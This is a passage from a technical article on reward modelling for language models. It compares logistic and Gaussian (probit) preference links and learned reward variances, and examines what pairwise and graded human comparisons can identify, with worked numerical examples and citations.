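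Noise that affects both responses equally cancels when an annotator compares them. Suppose each latent utility is r + c + e, where c is the annotator's general attitude to answers on this topic, with variance 9, and e is a reaction to the particular response, with variance 1. Each utility has variance 10, but because c cancels, the difference has variance 2, not the 20 that independent noise would give. At a margin of 1, the probability of preferring the better response is therefore 0.760 instead of 0.588. A model fitted to these votes under the independence assumption will learn variances that sum to 2. Those variances will not include the disagreement about the topic, which would be obvious if annotators rated each response on its own.

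In Thurstone's terms, the two utilities have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation can also be negative, for instance when two answers take opposite sides on a political question and anyone who likes one dislikes the other. With a correlation of −0.9, the variance of the difference is 38. The independent model must then give the responses variances that add up to 38, although their true variances add up to 20. The learned variance of a response can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which responses annotators compared it with.

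*Diverging Preferences* drops the independence assumption during training. It sets the correlation for each pair to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. If half the annotators call a tie, the constant is 1 and both standard deviations are 1, then S is 1 instead of the 1.41 it would be under independence. The researchers reason that people judge similar responses similarly. However, ties are an imperfect guide to correlation, since two very different responses can be equally good. The correlation comes from the labels, so it isn't available for new pairs, and the researchers use only the means and variances after training.

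### Variants and the labels they need

*Diverging Preferences* trains its mean-variance model on every annotator's vote, including ties and whether each preference was slight or significant. It treats the difference between the rewards of responses a and b as a normal variable and divides its range into five intervals. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for a, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for a, with matching negative intervals for b. The loss measures how far the predicted shares of the five labels are from the annotators' actual shares.

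These finer labels carry information that a plain choice leaves out. Under the probit link, a margin of 1 with an S of 1 and a margin of 2 with an S of 2 both put a's chance of winning at 84%. With the five intervals, the model predicts 24% ties and 0.6% significant preferences for b from the first pair of values, and 12% and 4% from the second. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the means and standard deviations, which comparisons alone do not determine.

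The researchers replaced the normal cumulative distribution with a logistic function, which made training more stable. Because the trained model uses a logistic curve despite its Gaussian derivation, any advantage it has over Bradley-Terry is hard to attribute to the shape of the normal distribution. They also added 0.05 to each of the five predicted probabilities and rescaled them, so every label gets a probability of at least 4%.

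*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), by Sun, Cheng and colleagues, uses ordinary comparisons but combines two kinds of noise. Each response's reward is drawn from a normal distribution, and the annotator then chooses between the two drawn rewards with logistic noise. The predicted probability is the average of σ(t), where t, the difference between the drawn rewards, is normal with mean m and standard deviation S. When S is zero this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues call their model a natural generalisation of it. With a margin of 1 and a variance of 1 for each response, the probability is 0.68, compared with 0.76 under the probit link. The average has no simple formula, so they estimate it from random samples.

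The variance should respond to votes much as it does in the probit model. At a margin of 1, raising S from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.313 to 0.361 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response, and reduces it from 1.313 to 1.193 if the annotator chose the other one. However, the code in the paper's appendix averages −log σ(t) over the samples, instead of taking the logarithm of the average σ(t). Because −log σ(t) is convex, more spread always increases this loss. At a margin of 1, raising S from 0 to 1 adds 0.094 whichever response the annotator chose, so a surprising vote no longer raises the variance. If the experiments used this code, the votes could affect the learned variances only indirectly, through the margins and the features that the two outputs share.

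Sun, Cheng and colleagues also argue that a variance means little without the distances between rewards. A standard deviation of 10 is large if other responses score 1 point away and negligible if they score 10,000 points away. They therefore measure a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses. They calculate overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distributions that barely overlap. Two responses with standard deviations of 1 and means 1 apart have a coefficient of 0.88. This measure does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but it brings back an ambiguity that the variance was meant to resolve, because distributions can overlap either when the rewards are uncertain or when the responses are about equally good.

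Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train the mean and variance on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The ratings come from HelpSteer2 and cover attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and a weighted sum of the attributes gives the reward. They treat the attributes as independent, which is doubtful given earlier work, cited in *Diverging Preferences*, in which people's ratings of correctness and overall quality agreed almost perfectly.

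Ratings of single responses have an advantage here because they show directly how much annotators differ. If two annotators rate a response 2 and 4, maximum likelihood gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. But this works only if the developer has each annotator's rating. HelpSteer2 originally came with ratings aggregated across annotators. A variance fitted to those would measure how hard the aggregate is to predict rather than how much annotators differ.

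Lou and colleagues tried a second loss. They draw a random rating from the predicted distribution and penalise its squared distance from the actual rating. On average, this penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so a predicted variance of zero always minimises it, even when annotators disagree. The model trained with this loss nevertheless scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark than the one trained by maximum likelihood, so a good benchmark score does not show that a model has learned a meaningful variance.

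| | Outputs for each response | Training labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Mean and standard deviation | One choice per pair | Probit link |
| *Diverging Preferences* | Mean and standard deviation | All annotators' choices, with ties and strength of preference | Match to the shares of five labels |
| Sun, Cheng and colleagues | Mean and log standard deviation | One choice per pair | Logistic link averaged over normal rewards |
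| Lou and colleagues | Mean and log standard deviation for each attribute | Attribute ratings of single responses | Normal likelihood, or squared error of a random draw |

### Opinions that are not bell-shaped

A categorical reward model replaces the bell curve with probabilities over a fixed list of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues use ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, with one network output for each. The probability that a beats b is the chance that a value drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b, with ties counting as half.

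This model can represent the students' split opinion. For example, it can give the answer with the grant an 80% chance of being worth 0.22 and a 20% chance of being worth 1, and give the answer without it a fixed value of 0.33. The answer with the grant then wins only 20% of the votes, as it should, but has the higher mean, 0.38. If the 20% outcome were worth 0.44 instead of 1, the predicted vote would be the same but the mean would fall to 0.27, so the model cannot learn how strongly the minority feels from this comparison alone.

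The categorical model has its own drawbacks. It still draws the values of the two responses independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilise training, so some of the spread in the model's predictions comes from the bonus rather than the votes.

Ratings of single responses let a developer learn more directly how opinions are distributed. *Diverging Preferences* trains a classifier on HelpSteer2's individual ratings from 1 to 5 and measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 if the classifier predicts an even split between 1 and 5, and zero if it predicts that everyone will give a 3.

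Ordinal models also use ordered grades, such as bad, normal and good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the reward as a random variable and does not require it to be normal. Energy-based models are the most flexible. The network assigns an energy to every possible reward value, and the probability density is proportional to e^(−energy), so the curve can have any number of peaks. The developer then has to compute or approximate an integral so that the total probability is one. The Gaussian model needs only a mean and a variance for each response, and it gives the probability of preference in a single formula.

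## Whether the shape of the curve matters

When the noise is fixed and equal, the Bradley-Terry model and the equal-variance probit model differ only in the shape of their curves. They make nearly the same predictions for most pairs, but a label that contradicts a confident prediction affects them differently.

### Less than one percentage point apart

Let z be the margin in probit units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The probit probability is then Φ(z), and the logistic curve σ(1.702z) stays within 0.01 of it at every margin. At a z of 0.57, the logistic curve gives 0.725 and the normal curve 0.716. They cross near 1.21, where both give 0.887, and beyond that point the normal curve is higher. Feiveson (2010), in *probit vs. logit*, a post to a statistics mailing list, fits the constant by least squares and gets 1.701. With this constant,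 the largest difference is at about 2.04, where the normal curve gives 0.979 and the logistic curve 0.970.

The constant depends on how the curves are matched. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) gives both noise distributions the same variance, which yields a constant of about 1.814 and a maximum gap of 0.023 between the curves. Reward modelling doesn't require choosing a constant, because the network can rescale its scores during training to suit the link function.

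Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyses a real example. In Vienna, 303 economics students compared six European business schools, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. Cattelan counts each "no preference" as half a vote for each school and fits the probit model, with Stockholm's score set to zero. The table lists the probit scores with the win totals and the logistic model's scores for the same votes.

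| School | Wins | Probit score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1,138 | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| Paris | 809 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Barcelona | 708.5 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| St. Gallen | 703 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Milan | 610.5 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Stockholm | 485 | 0 | 0 |

Both models give the same order, and each logistic score is about 1.62 times the probit score. The models disagree most about London against Stockholm, where the logistic model predicts that London wins 83.2% of the votes and the probit model predicts 83.7%. London actually won 85.6%. Over the fifteen pairs, each model's prediction differs from the students' observed vote share by 1.4 percentage points on average, which is more than the two models differ from each other on any pair.

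### A test with three responses

The win rate for a single pair cannot distinguish the logistic model from the Gaussian, because either can match any win rate by adjusting the margin. With three responses, the margins for a over b and b over c must add up to the margin for a over c, so two of the win rates determine the third. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives each model's rule for calculating the third win rate from the other two.

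If a beats b and b beats c, each 80% of the time, the logistic model multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 in each pair to give 16 to 1 for a over c, or 94.1%. The probit model adds normal deviates instead. A rate of 80% corresponds to a deviate of 0.8416, and doubling it gives 1.683, or 95.4%.

The last column below gives the number of labels on the pair a and c that a researcher would need to tell the predictions apart, with a 5% risk of rejecting a true model and an 80% chance of rejecting a false one. These numbers apply if the researcher knows the other two rates exactly.

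| Rate for a over b and for b over c | Logistic prediction for a over c | Probit prediction for a over c | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | about 730,000 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | about 2,400 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | about 1,300 |

If the researcher must estimate all three rates, the 80% case requires roughly 4,000 labels on each pair. Preference datasets seldom have more than a few labels per pair, and many of their pairs are close, where the test is weakest. Pooling many triples would help, but the researcher would then have to assume that nothing else, such as unequal noise, affects the sums.

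### What the classical studies found

In his 1959 book, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom that implies the logistic model. Yellott recounts that the book included a table showing that the model's predictions for pairs were virtually identical to those of Thurstone's Case V.

Yellott also proves that the resemblance is not exact. Two models are equivalent for paired comparisons if they allow the same sets of win probabilities, a definition he takes from earlier work that includes Burke and Zinnes's *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965). Equivalent models must agree on every three-response test. The function that converts one model's margins into the other's must therefore preserve sums, and the only continuous functions that do so are multiplications by a constant. This means two links are equivalent only if one is a horizontally stretched copy of the other. The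 logistic and normal curves are not, so enough data would always distinguish them.

Even a cruder curve can be hard to rule out in practice. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed a threshold model of choice that, for pairs, is equivalent to assuming that noise differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The model predicts 92.0% in the 80% test. Yellott reports that this model, the logistic model and Case V all fitted Dawkins's extensive paired-comparison data very well.

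*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) puts both links into one family based on point-scoring games. In each game, a and b score points at random moments, each at its own average rate, and the first to reach k points wins. When k is 1, the win probability follows the Bradley-Terry model, and as k grows the curve approaches Thurstone's. With k = 2, the model gives 94.7% in the 80% test, between the logistic and probit predictions.

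Statisticians have also found the two models hard to tell apart outside paired comparisons. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, describes a 1967 study in which Chambers and Cox designed tests that took each model in turn as the null hypothesis. Their simulations showed that the tests needed fairly large samples to have much power. Chen and Tsurumi (2010), whom Giles also summarises, tried five criteria for choosing the better model. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. Two worked when one outcome was much rarer, but only with at least 1,000 observations.

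The balance of outcomes has no direct counterpart in preference data, since a developer can swap "first" and "second" in any pair without changing the information. The number of pairs with lopsided win rates matters instead. That may explain why chess, with its large differences in skill, could favour one curve. Sun and colleagues, citing work on chess ratings, say that the logistic form became standard because it fit the data better and was mathematically convenient. Tsukida and Gupta give little weight to the convenience, because computers now evaluate the normal curve easily.

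The links differ more when people choose from several options at once. Yellott imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, then choosing again from several identical copies of each. Among models with independent, equal noise, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees that the probability of choosing coffee stays the same. Suppose a beats b 80% of the time, and an annotator picks the best from ten copies of a and ten of b. The logistic model still predicts that a copy of a wins 80% of the time, but the probit model predicts more than 90%. Both predictions assume an independent error for every copy, which is implausible for identical texts but less so for ten different responses of similar quality.

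### Confidently wrong labels

Suppose the model scores a above b by z probit units, but b is labelled the winner. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(1.702z)), which soon becomes almost linear as z grows. The probit loss is −log Φ(−z), which for large z is close to z²/2 + log(z√(2π)), so it grows quadratically. The gradients in the table measure how strongly the label pushes the margin down, per probit unit.

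| Margin against the label | Logistic loss | Probit loss | Logistic gradient | Probit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

As a prediction gets worse, the probit gradient keeps growing, but the logistic gradient never exceeds 1.702. When the predicted reward difference is four units in the wrong direction, the label has a probability of about 1 in 900 under the logistic model and about 1 in 32,000 under the probit model. These probabilities differ by only 0.001, but the loss depends on their logarithms, so the difference has a large effect.

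This makes the probit model more sensitive to mislabelled pairs, such as those where an annotator clicked the wrong button. Because responses share features, mislabelled pairs also distort the model's predictions for correctly labelled ones. Suppose a response's score is one weight times one feature. Half the pairs are near pairs, which differ by 1 in that feature, and half are far pairs, which differ by 4. Annotators pick the higher-scoring response 80% of the time in near pairs and every time in far pairs. When fitted by maximum likelihood, the logistic model predicts 81.2% for the near pairs and the probit model predicts 80.3%.

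If 1% of the labels on the far pairs are flipped, the logistic prediction for the near pairs falls to 78.3% and the probit prediction to 75.2%, although no label on a near pair has changed. The drop is about three percentage points for the logistic model and five for the probit model. Both predictions fall because each model has to lower the weight to make the flipped labels less improbable.

A surprising label may be a mistake, or it may reflect an unusual but sincere opinion. If the noise is normally distributed, the probit model gives that opinion the right weight. The logistic link is the safer choice when a developer cannot tell mistakes from rare opinions.

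Modelling annotators' mistakes directly would make the choice of link less important. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a label that contradicts a margin of four probit units has a loss of about 3.0 under either link. The gradient of that loss is 0.03 under the logistic link and 0.002 under the probit, so the label has little effect on the fit in either case.

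### Scores at extreme win rates

The tails also determine how large the score margin between two responses must be to explain a lopsided vote. Tsukida and Gupta note that the logistic model gives slightly smaller margins than the probit model for win rates near one half and larger margins for rates near 0 or 1. The logistic margins in the table are divided by 1.702 to put them in probit units.

| Win rate | Probit margin | Logistic margin |
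|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.70 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.06 |

Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76 to the probit margin and 1.36 to the logistic one. A reward model with a logistic link therefore spreads its clearest winners and losers further apart. Most datasets provide little evidence about which spacing is right, because distinguishing 99% from 99.9% requires hundreds of votes on a pair. In those datasets, the margins come largely from the assumed curve and how the network extrapolates.

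An undefeated response gets an infinite score under both models, as Cattelan points out, unless the developer penalises large scores. Tsukida and Gupta treat the scores as draws from a standard normal distribution, which adds half the sum of the squared scores to the loss and keeps it convex. Without a penalty, gradient descent on a pair in which one response always wins widens the logistic margin roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The probit margin grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of that logarithm, so it depends less on when the developer stops training.

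### Win totals and weighted pairs

The two models also use the votes differently. Let w(a,b) be the number of times a beat b, n(a,b) the number of times annotators compared them, and p(a,b) the model's probability that a wins. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), so raising r(a) changes the logistic log-likelihood at the rate

Σ [w(a,b)(1 − p(a,b)) − w(b,a) p(a,b)] = Σ [w(a,b) − n(a,b) p(a,b)],

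where the sums run over all opponents b. At the best fit this is zero for every response:

Σ w(a,b) = Σ n(a,b) p(a,b).

The left side is a's win total, and the right side is its expected win total under the model. Given how often each pair was compared, the votes affect the logistic scores only through the win totals. For example, the logistic scores for the six business schools depend on the win column and the number of comparisons per pair, but not on which school beat which.

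For the probit model, with scores in probit units, the same steps give

Σ v(a,b) [w(a,b) − n(a,b) p(a,b)] = 0, where v = φ(z) / (p(1 − p)).

In the probit model, each pair has its own weight v, which is 1.60 when the model predicts an even split, 1.75 at 80% and 2.69 at 99%. An unexpected result in a pair predicted at 99% therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as one in an even pair, which is why the model reacts so strongly to wrong labels when its prediction is confident.

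Two datasets with the same win totals show how the logistic and probit models differ. In each, annotators vote 100 times on every pair among responses a, b and c. In the first, a beats b 80 times, b beats c 80 times and a beats c 94 times. In the second, the corresponding counts are 76, 76 and 98. The win totals for a, b and c are 174, 100 and 26 in both, so the logistic model gives the same scores, with neighbouring responses 1.38 apart. The probit model puts neighbours 0.81 apart in the first dataset and 0.83 apart in the second. Its weights therefore change the scores, but only by about 2%, even with this rather large rearrangement of votes.

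Win totals are rarely meaningful in reward modelling, because most responses appear in only one comparison, but the result carries over to features. If a developer trains only the final linear layer under the logistic link, the votes affect the solution only through the sum of the chosen responses' features. At the best fit, that sum equals its expected value under the fitted model. Under the probit link, the lopsided pairs again get more weight.

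### The link in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, usually has a logistic loss too. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lays out the derivation, including where it uses the logistic curve.

It starts from the RLHF objective, in which the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀ is λ times a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The ideal policy π(y) is then proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/λ), and solving for the reward gives

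r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + C,

where C is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting b's reward from a's removes C and leaves a margin that depends only on the policy:

h = λ [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

The derivation up to this point does not involve annotators or noise. The exponential in the policy formula comes from the KL penalty, although it resembles the Bradley-Terry formula. The logistic model enters only in the last step, when DPO puts h into the loss −log σ(h) for a pair in which a won. A developer who assumes equal Gaussian noise could use −log Φ(h/1.702) instead and keep the rest of the derivation.

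The change would matter mainly for pairs on which annotators nearly all agree. Suppose λ is 1 and the original model finds a and b equally likely. If annotators prefer a 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy favours a by odds of 4 to 1 under the logistic loss and 4.2 to 1 under the probit loss. If they prefer a 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 under the logistic loss and 52 to 1 under the probit loss. A smaller λ widens the gap. Reducing it to 0.5 squares the odds, giving about 9,800 to 1 and 2,700 to 1. The probit loss would also make training more sensitive to mislabelled pairs, as it does in a reward model.

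Developers already use other losses on the same quantity. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in the version that Calandriello and colleagues use, has the loss max(0, 1 − h). Much like the logistic loss, it grows linearly when the policy ranks the pair opposite to the label, but it is zero once h reaches 1. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the reward in the objective with the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy, which leads to a squared loss that pulls h/λ towards 1/(2λ).

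For one pair with an 80–20 split, IPO's squared loss is smallest at an h of 0.3, and the logistic loss at 1.39. If every annotator prefers a, the squared loss is smallest at 0.5, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as h grows, which can drive the probability of the rejected response towards zero. Calandriello and colleagues give this lack of regularisation as one of the motivations for IPO. With a probit loss, h would grow more slowly but still without limit.

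## What comparisons can and cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Comparisons identify less in the Gaussian model than in the logistic one because the Gaussian model learns its noise, and so lacks the fixed noise scale that the logistic model uses as its unit for scores.

### Shifts and scales

With fixed noise, unlimited comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. Scores of 4 on one prompt and 6 on another therefore do not show that the second response is better.

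The shift can matter within a single prompt too, if the developer has separate scores for different groups. Suppose group A scores response a at 0 and response b at 2, while group B scores them at 4 and 1. A developer who wants to protect the worse-off group compares the lowest scores, 0 for a and 1 for b, and picks b. Adding 10 to both of group A's scores fits its votes equally well, but the lowest scores are then 4 and 1, and the developer picks a. The average score favours a in both cases. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores (plus a constant) rank responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the votes.

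Comparisons also cannot identify the overall scale of the means and standard deviations in the Gaussian model. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The constant cancels because the probability depends on m/S, the margin divided by the combined standard deviation. For example, the first response has a 76.0% chance of winning whether the means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 5 and 0 with standard deviations of 5.

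The proposition uses one shift and one scaling constant for the whole dataset. When annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own shift and constant. Suppose the true standard deviations are 0.5 for every answer to an arithmetic question and 3 for every answer to a political question. A model that doubles all the arithmetic means and divides all the political means by 3 can use a standard deviation of 1 for both and still fit every vote. Closer votes on the political question could therefore come from noisier opinions or from narrower margins, and the comparisons alone cannot show that one prompt's answers have a higher variance than another's. The logistic model does not solve this problem, because it attributes the whole difference to margins.

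Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, preserves the order of their means. It also preserves the order of the risk-averse scores, because a quantile of a normal distribution is its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Best-of-N sampling with either score would therefore make the same choices as before the change. In reinforcement learning with a penalty, however, multiplying one prompt's scores by 3 has the same effect as dividing that prompt's penalty by 3.

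Shifting all the means on a prompt by the same amount also affects summaries of a whole dataset, such as the ratio Siththaranjan and colleagues use to measure hidden context, which is the variance of the means divided by the total variance. Take two prompts with two responses each, where the means are 0 and 2 on both prompts and every variance is 1. The ratio is 0.5. If the model adds 10 to both means on the second prompt, the ratio rises to 0.96, although no preference probability has changed. Anyone who compares this ratio between datasets has to assume that training determines these shifts in much the same way each time.

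### Counting responses

If a prompt has n responses, the Gaussian model has n means and n standard deviations. The free shift and the free constant remove two of these, leaving 2n − 2 to estimate. The data supply at most one probability per pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in total.

| Responses to the prompt | Quantities to estimate | Pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
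| 5 | 8 | 10 |

A developer therefore needs at least four responses to a prompt, with enough votes on all six pairs to estimate each probability. With only four responses, no proportions are left to test whether the model fits, whereas Thurstone's thirteen groups gave him 78 proportions for 24 unknowns.

Having enough probabilities does not guarantee good estimates. The table below gives two sets of values for four responses to one prompt.

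| Response | Mean, first set | Standard deviation, first set | Mean, second set | Standard deviation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| d | 3 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.25 |

In the first set, all four responses are equally noisy. In the second, the best response has more than twice the standard deviation of the worst. Yet the two sets give probabilities within 0.15 percentage points of each other on every pair, because the gaps between the means in the second set widen as the noise grows. Distinguishing the sets would take roughly 200,000 votes on each of the six pairs. Adding more responses between a and d would help little, since their means could be spaced in the same way.

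Comparisons therefore provide very weak evidence about whether better responses are also more divisive. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons learned strongly correlated means and standard deviations. The correlation could be real, but if it were not, training on comparisons would do little to correct it.

A single unusually noisy response is easier to detect. Suppose the means are again 0, 1, 2 and 3, but b has a standard deviation of 2 and the others have 1. Then b beats a 67% of the time, and c beats b equally often. If the noise were equal, those two rates would imply that c beats a 81% of the time, but the actual rate is 92%. A developer who already knew the first two rates could detect this difference with a few dozen votes between a and c.

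### Two responses compared once

Most reward-modelling datasets have two responses per prompt and one vote on each pair. Even unlimited votes on a pair would determine only m/S. The network still returns two means and two standard deviations, which it has to infer from similar responses to other prompts.

Suppose when two plain answers differ by one step in quality, the better one wins 76% of the time. When one answer is sarcastic, the better one wins only 62%, whether the sarcastic answer is the better or the worse one. If people disliked sarcasm, the sarcastic answer would win less often than a plain answer of the same quality in both cases. Both results instead move towards an even split, so the network can fit them by giving sarcastic answers more noise. If one step in quality is a margin of 1 and plain answers have a standard deviation of 1, sarcastic answers need a standard deviation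 of 3.

This inference assumes that one step in quality counts the same on every prompt. If sarcastic answers appear mainly on light-hearted prompts, annotators may care less about quality on those prompts. A margin of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 1 for every answer would also give 62%. The network takes the prompt as input, so it can represent either explanation. Which one it learns depends on its architecture, its initial noise level and how long the developer trains it.

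Pairs with close votes would most interest a developer looking for contested responses, but they provide the least information about the noise. An even split provides none, because equal means give a probability of one half whether people agree about both answers or are sharply divided. If the developer knew the margin exactly and had 100 votes, the standard error of S would be about 13% of its value for a true split of 90 to 10, 50% for 60 to 40 and 250% for 52 to 48.

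### When comparisons cannot rank the averages

These limits hold even if every opinion follows a normal distribution. Without that assumption, comparisons may not even show which of two responses has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses and a coin flip.

Everyone values response a at 0. In the first case, half the annotators value response b at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In the second case, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. The votes split evenly in both cases. An algorithm that always returns the same scores for the same data must rank a and b the same way in both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. More votes would not help, because the two cases produce the same distribution of votes.

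The problem persists when there is noise beyond the coin flip in the example. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous preference model with at least two responses and two types of annotator. Among the students discussed earlier, 80% value information about the grant at −1 and 20% value it at 9, compared with 0 for an answer without it. If each student votes with logistic noise, the answer with the grant wins 41.5% of the votes, although its average value is 1. It would win the same share if every student valued it at −0.34.

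The Gaussian assumption removes this ambiguity by excluding such populations. Under this assumption, the response that wins a majority has the higher mean, and an even split implies equal means. In the coin-flip example, the Gaussian model would give b a mean of 0 in both cases, although the true means are 1 and −1. It also could not estimate b's standard deviation, which is 2 in both. The assumption is reasonable when opinions vary for many small, unrelated reasons, but much less so when people fall into two camps. The votes on one pair cannot show which situation applies.

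Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the logistic model recovers the order of the average values if the noise is independent with the same distribution for every response, and if arbitrarily small differences between two errors are possible. The coin-flip example breaks both conditions, since only b is noisy and its error is always +2 or −2. Gaussian noise with unequal variances breaks only the first condition.

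### A reference response

The simplest remedy is to choose one response to each prompt, such as an answer from the original language model, and set its mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1. This removes the free shift and the free constant, so every other value is well defined within that prompt.

The convention does not make variances comparable across prompts. A divisive answer to a political question gets a standard deviation of 1 if the reference answer is equally divisive, and an uncontroversial answer to an arithmetic question also gets 1 if its reference is equally uncontroversial. Setting the average variance on each prompt to 1 has the same drawback.

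Comparisons between responses to different prompts could provide a common unit. Suppose the developer knows the means and standard deviations on each of two prompts up to a shift and a scaling constant. The developer then needs at least two well-measured comparisons across the prompts to find the shift and constant that line up one prompt with the other. Sun and colleagues simulated such comparisons for another purpose, but people may find them harder to make than comparisons within a prompt.

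### More votes, and two votes from one person

More votes on the same pair make the estimated probability more precise but do not separate m from S. If 600 out of 1,000 annotators prefer a, the developer knows that m/S is close to 0.25, but not whether the pair resembles the pancake recipes or the abortion answers.

Knowing which votes came from the same person helps distinguish annotators who are unsure from annotators who disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of votes favour a, and each annotator judges the pair twice. If every annotator independently chooses a with probability 60% each time, an annotator's two votes agree 52% of the time. If 60% of annotators always choose a and the rest always choose b, an annotator's two votes always agree. Anonymous single votes would split 60/40 in both cases.

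Shirali and colleagues state that, with anonymous data, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across annotators. M-estimators choose the parameters that minimise an average loss over the data points. Gaussian reward models trained on anonymous votes belong to this class. They can return a variance, but only their assumptions about the noise connect it to the actual differences between people.

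As a remedy, Shirali and colleagues match each comparison with another one by the same annotator. Their model gives each person logistic noise of a fixed size, which serves as the unit for measuring differences between people. They use the estimated variance V to correct direct preference optimization, replacing the usual probability σ(m) with

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where m is now the average margin and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. If half the annotators have a margin of 2 and half have a margin of 0, the average margin is 1 and V is 1. The usual formula gives 0.731, the corrected one gives 0.686, and the true share of votes is 0.690. The approximation is worse when people differ more. With margins of 3 and −1, the correction lowers the prediction from 0.731 to 0.549, but the true share is 0.611.

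Some difficulties remain even when much more is known about the annotators. If every type of annotator labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can construct a loss that trains the policy directly and leads to the best policy as data accumulate. However, this loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss with this guarantee can use the others. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type, which requires more training and storage.

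### Graded labels

Many annotators say which response they prefer and how much better it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these grades by dividing the range of possible margins with learned thresholds. If ζ is the threshold between "slightly better" and "better", the probability of a grade no higher than "slightly better" is σ(ζ − m) for a margin m. Minimising the loss fits the scores and thresholds together.

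The noise in their model is fixed, so their experiments do not test whether grades can identify a variance. Mathematically, grades appear able to do so. Two pairs whose votes split evenly can serve as an example, using the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 from *Diverging Preferences*.

| Combined standard deviation S | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
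| 1 | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 38% |

The margin is zero in both rows, but the grades distinguish two equally good answers from two that people disagree about. Since we can find both m and S for each pair from the grades, three responses are enough to find the individual variances. For responses a, b and c, the variance of a is [S²(a,b) + S²(a,c) − S²(b,c)]/2.

If the model also learns the thresholds, multiplying the means, standard deviations and thresholds by the same constant still leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But if all prompts share the same thresholds, the whole dataset has only one such constant, and the developer can set it by fixing one threshold. Variances are then comparable across prompts, provided that annotators mean the same thing by "significantly better" when they judge arithmetic and when they judge politics.

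Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well thresholds handle imperfect grading by moving every training label by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench was between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. They attribute this to the thresholds, which adjust to a consistent bias in the grades. A single set of thresholds could not adjust in the same way if annotators graded strictly on some prompts and generously on others. In a model with learned variance, the variance might then reflect this difference in grading rather than a difference in disagreement.

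When the noise is fixed, a model with learned thresholds can still have no finite solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

### Response times

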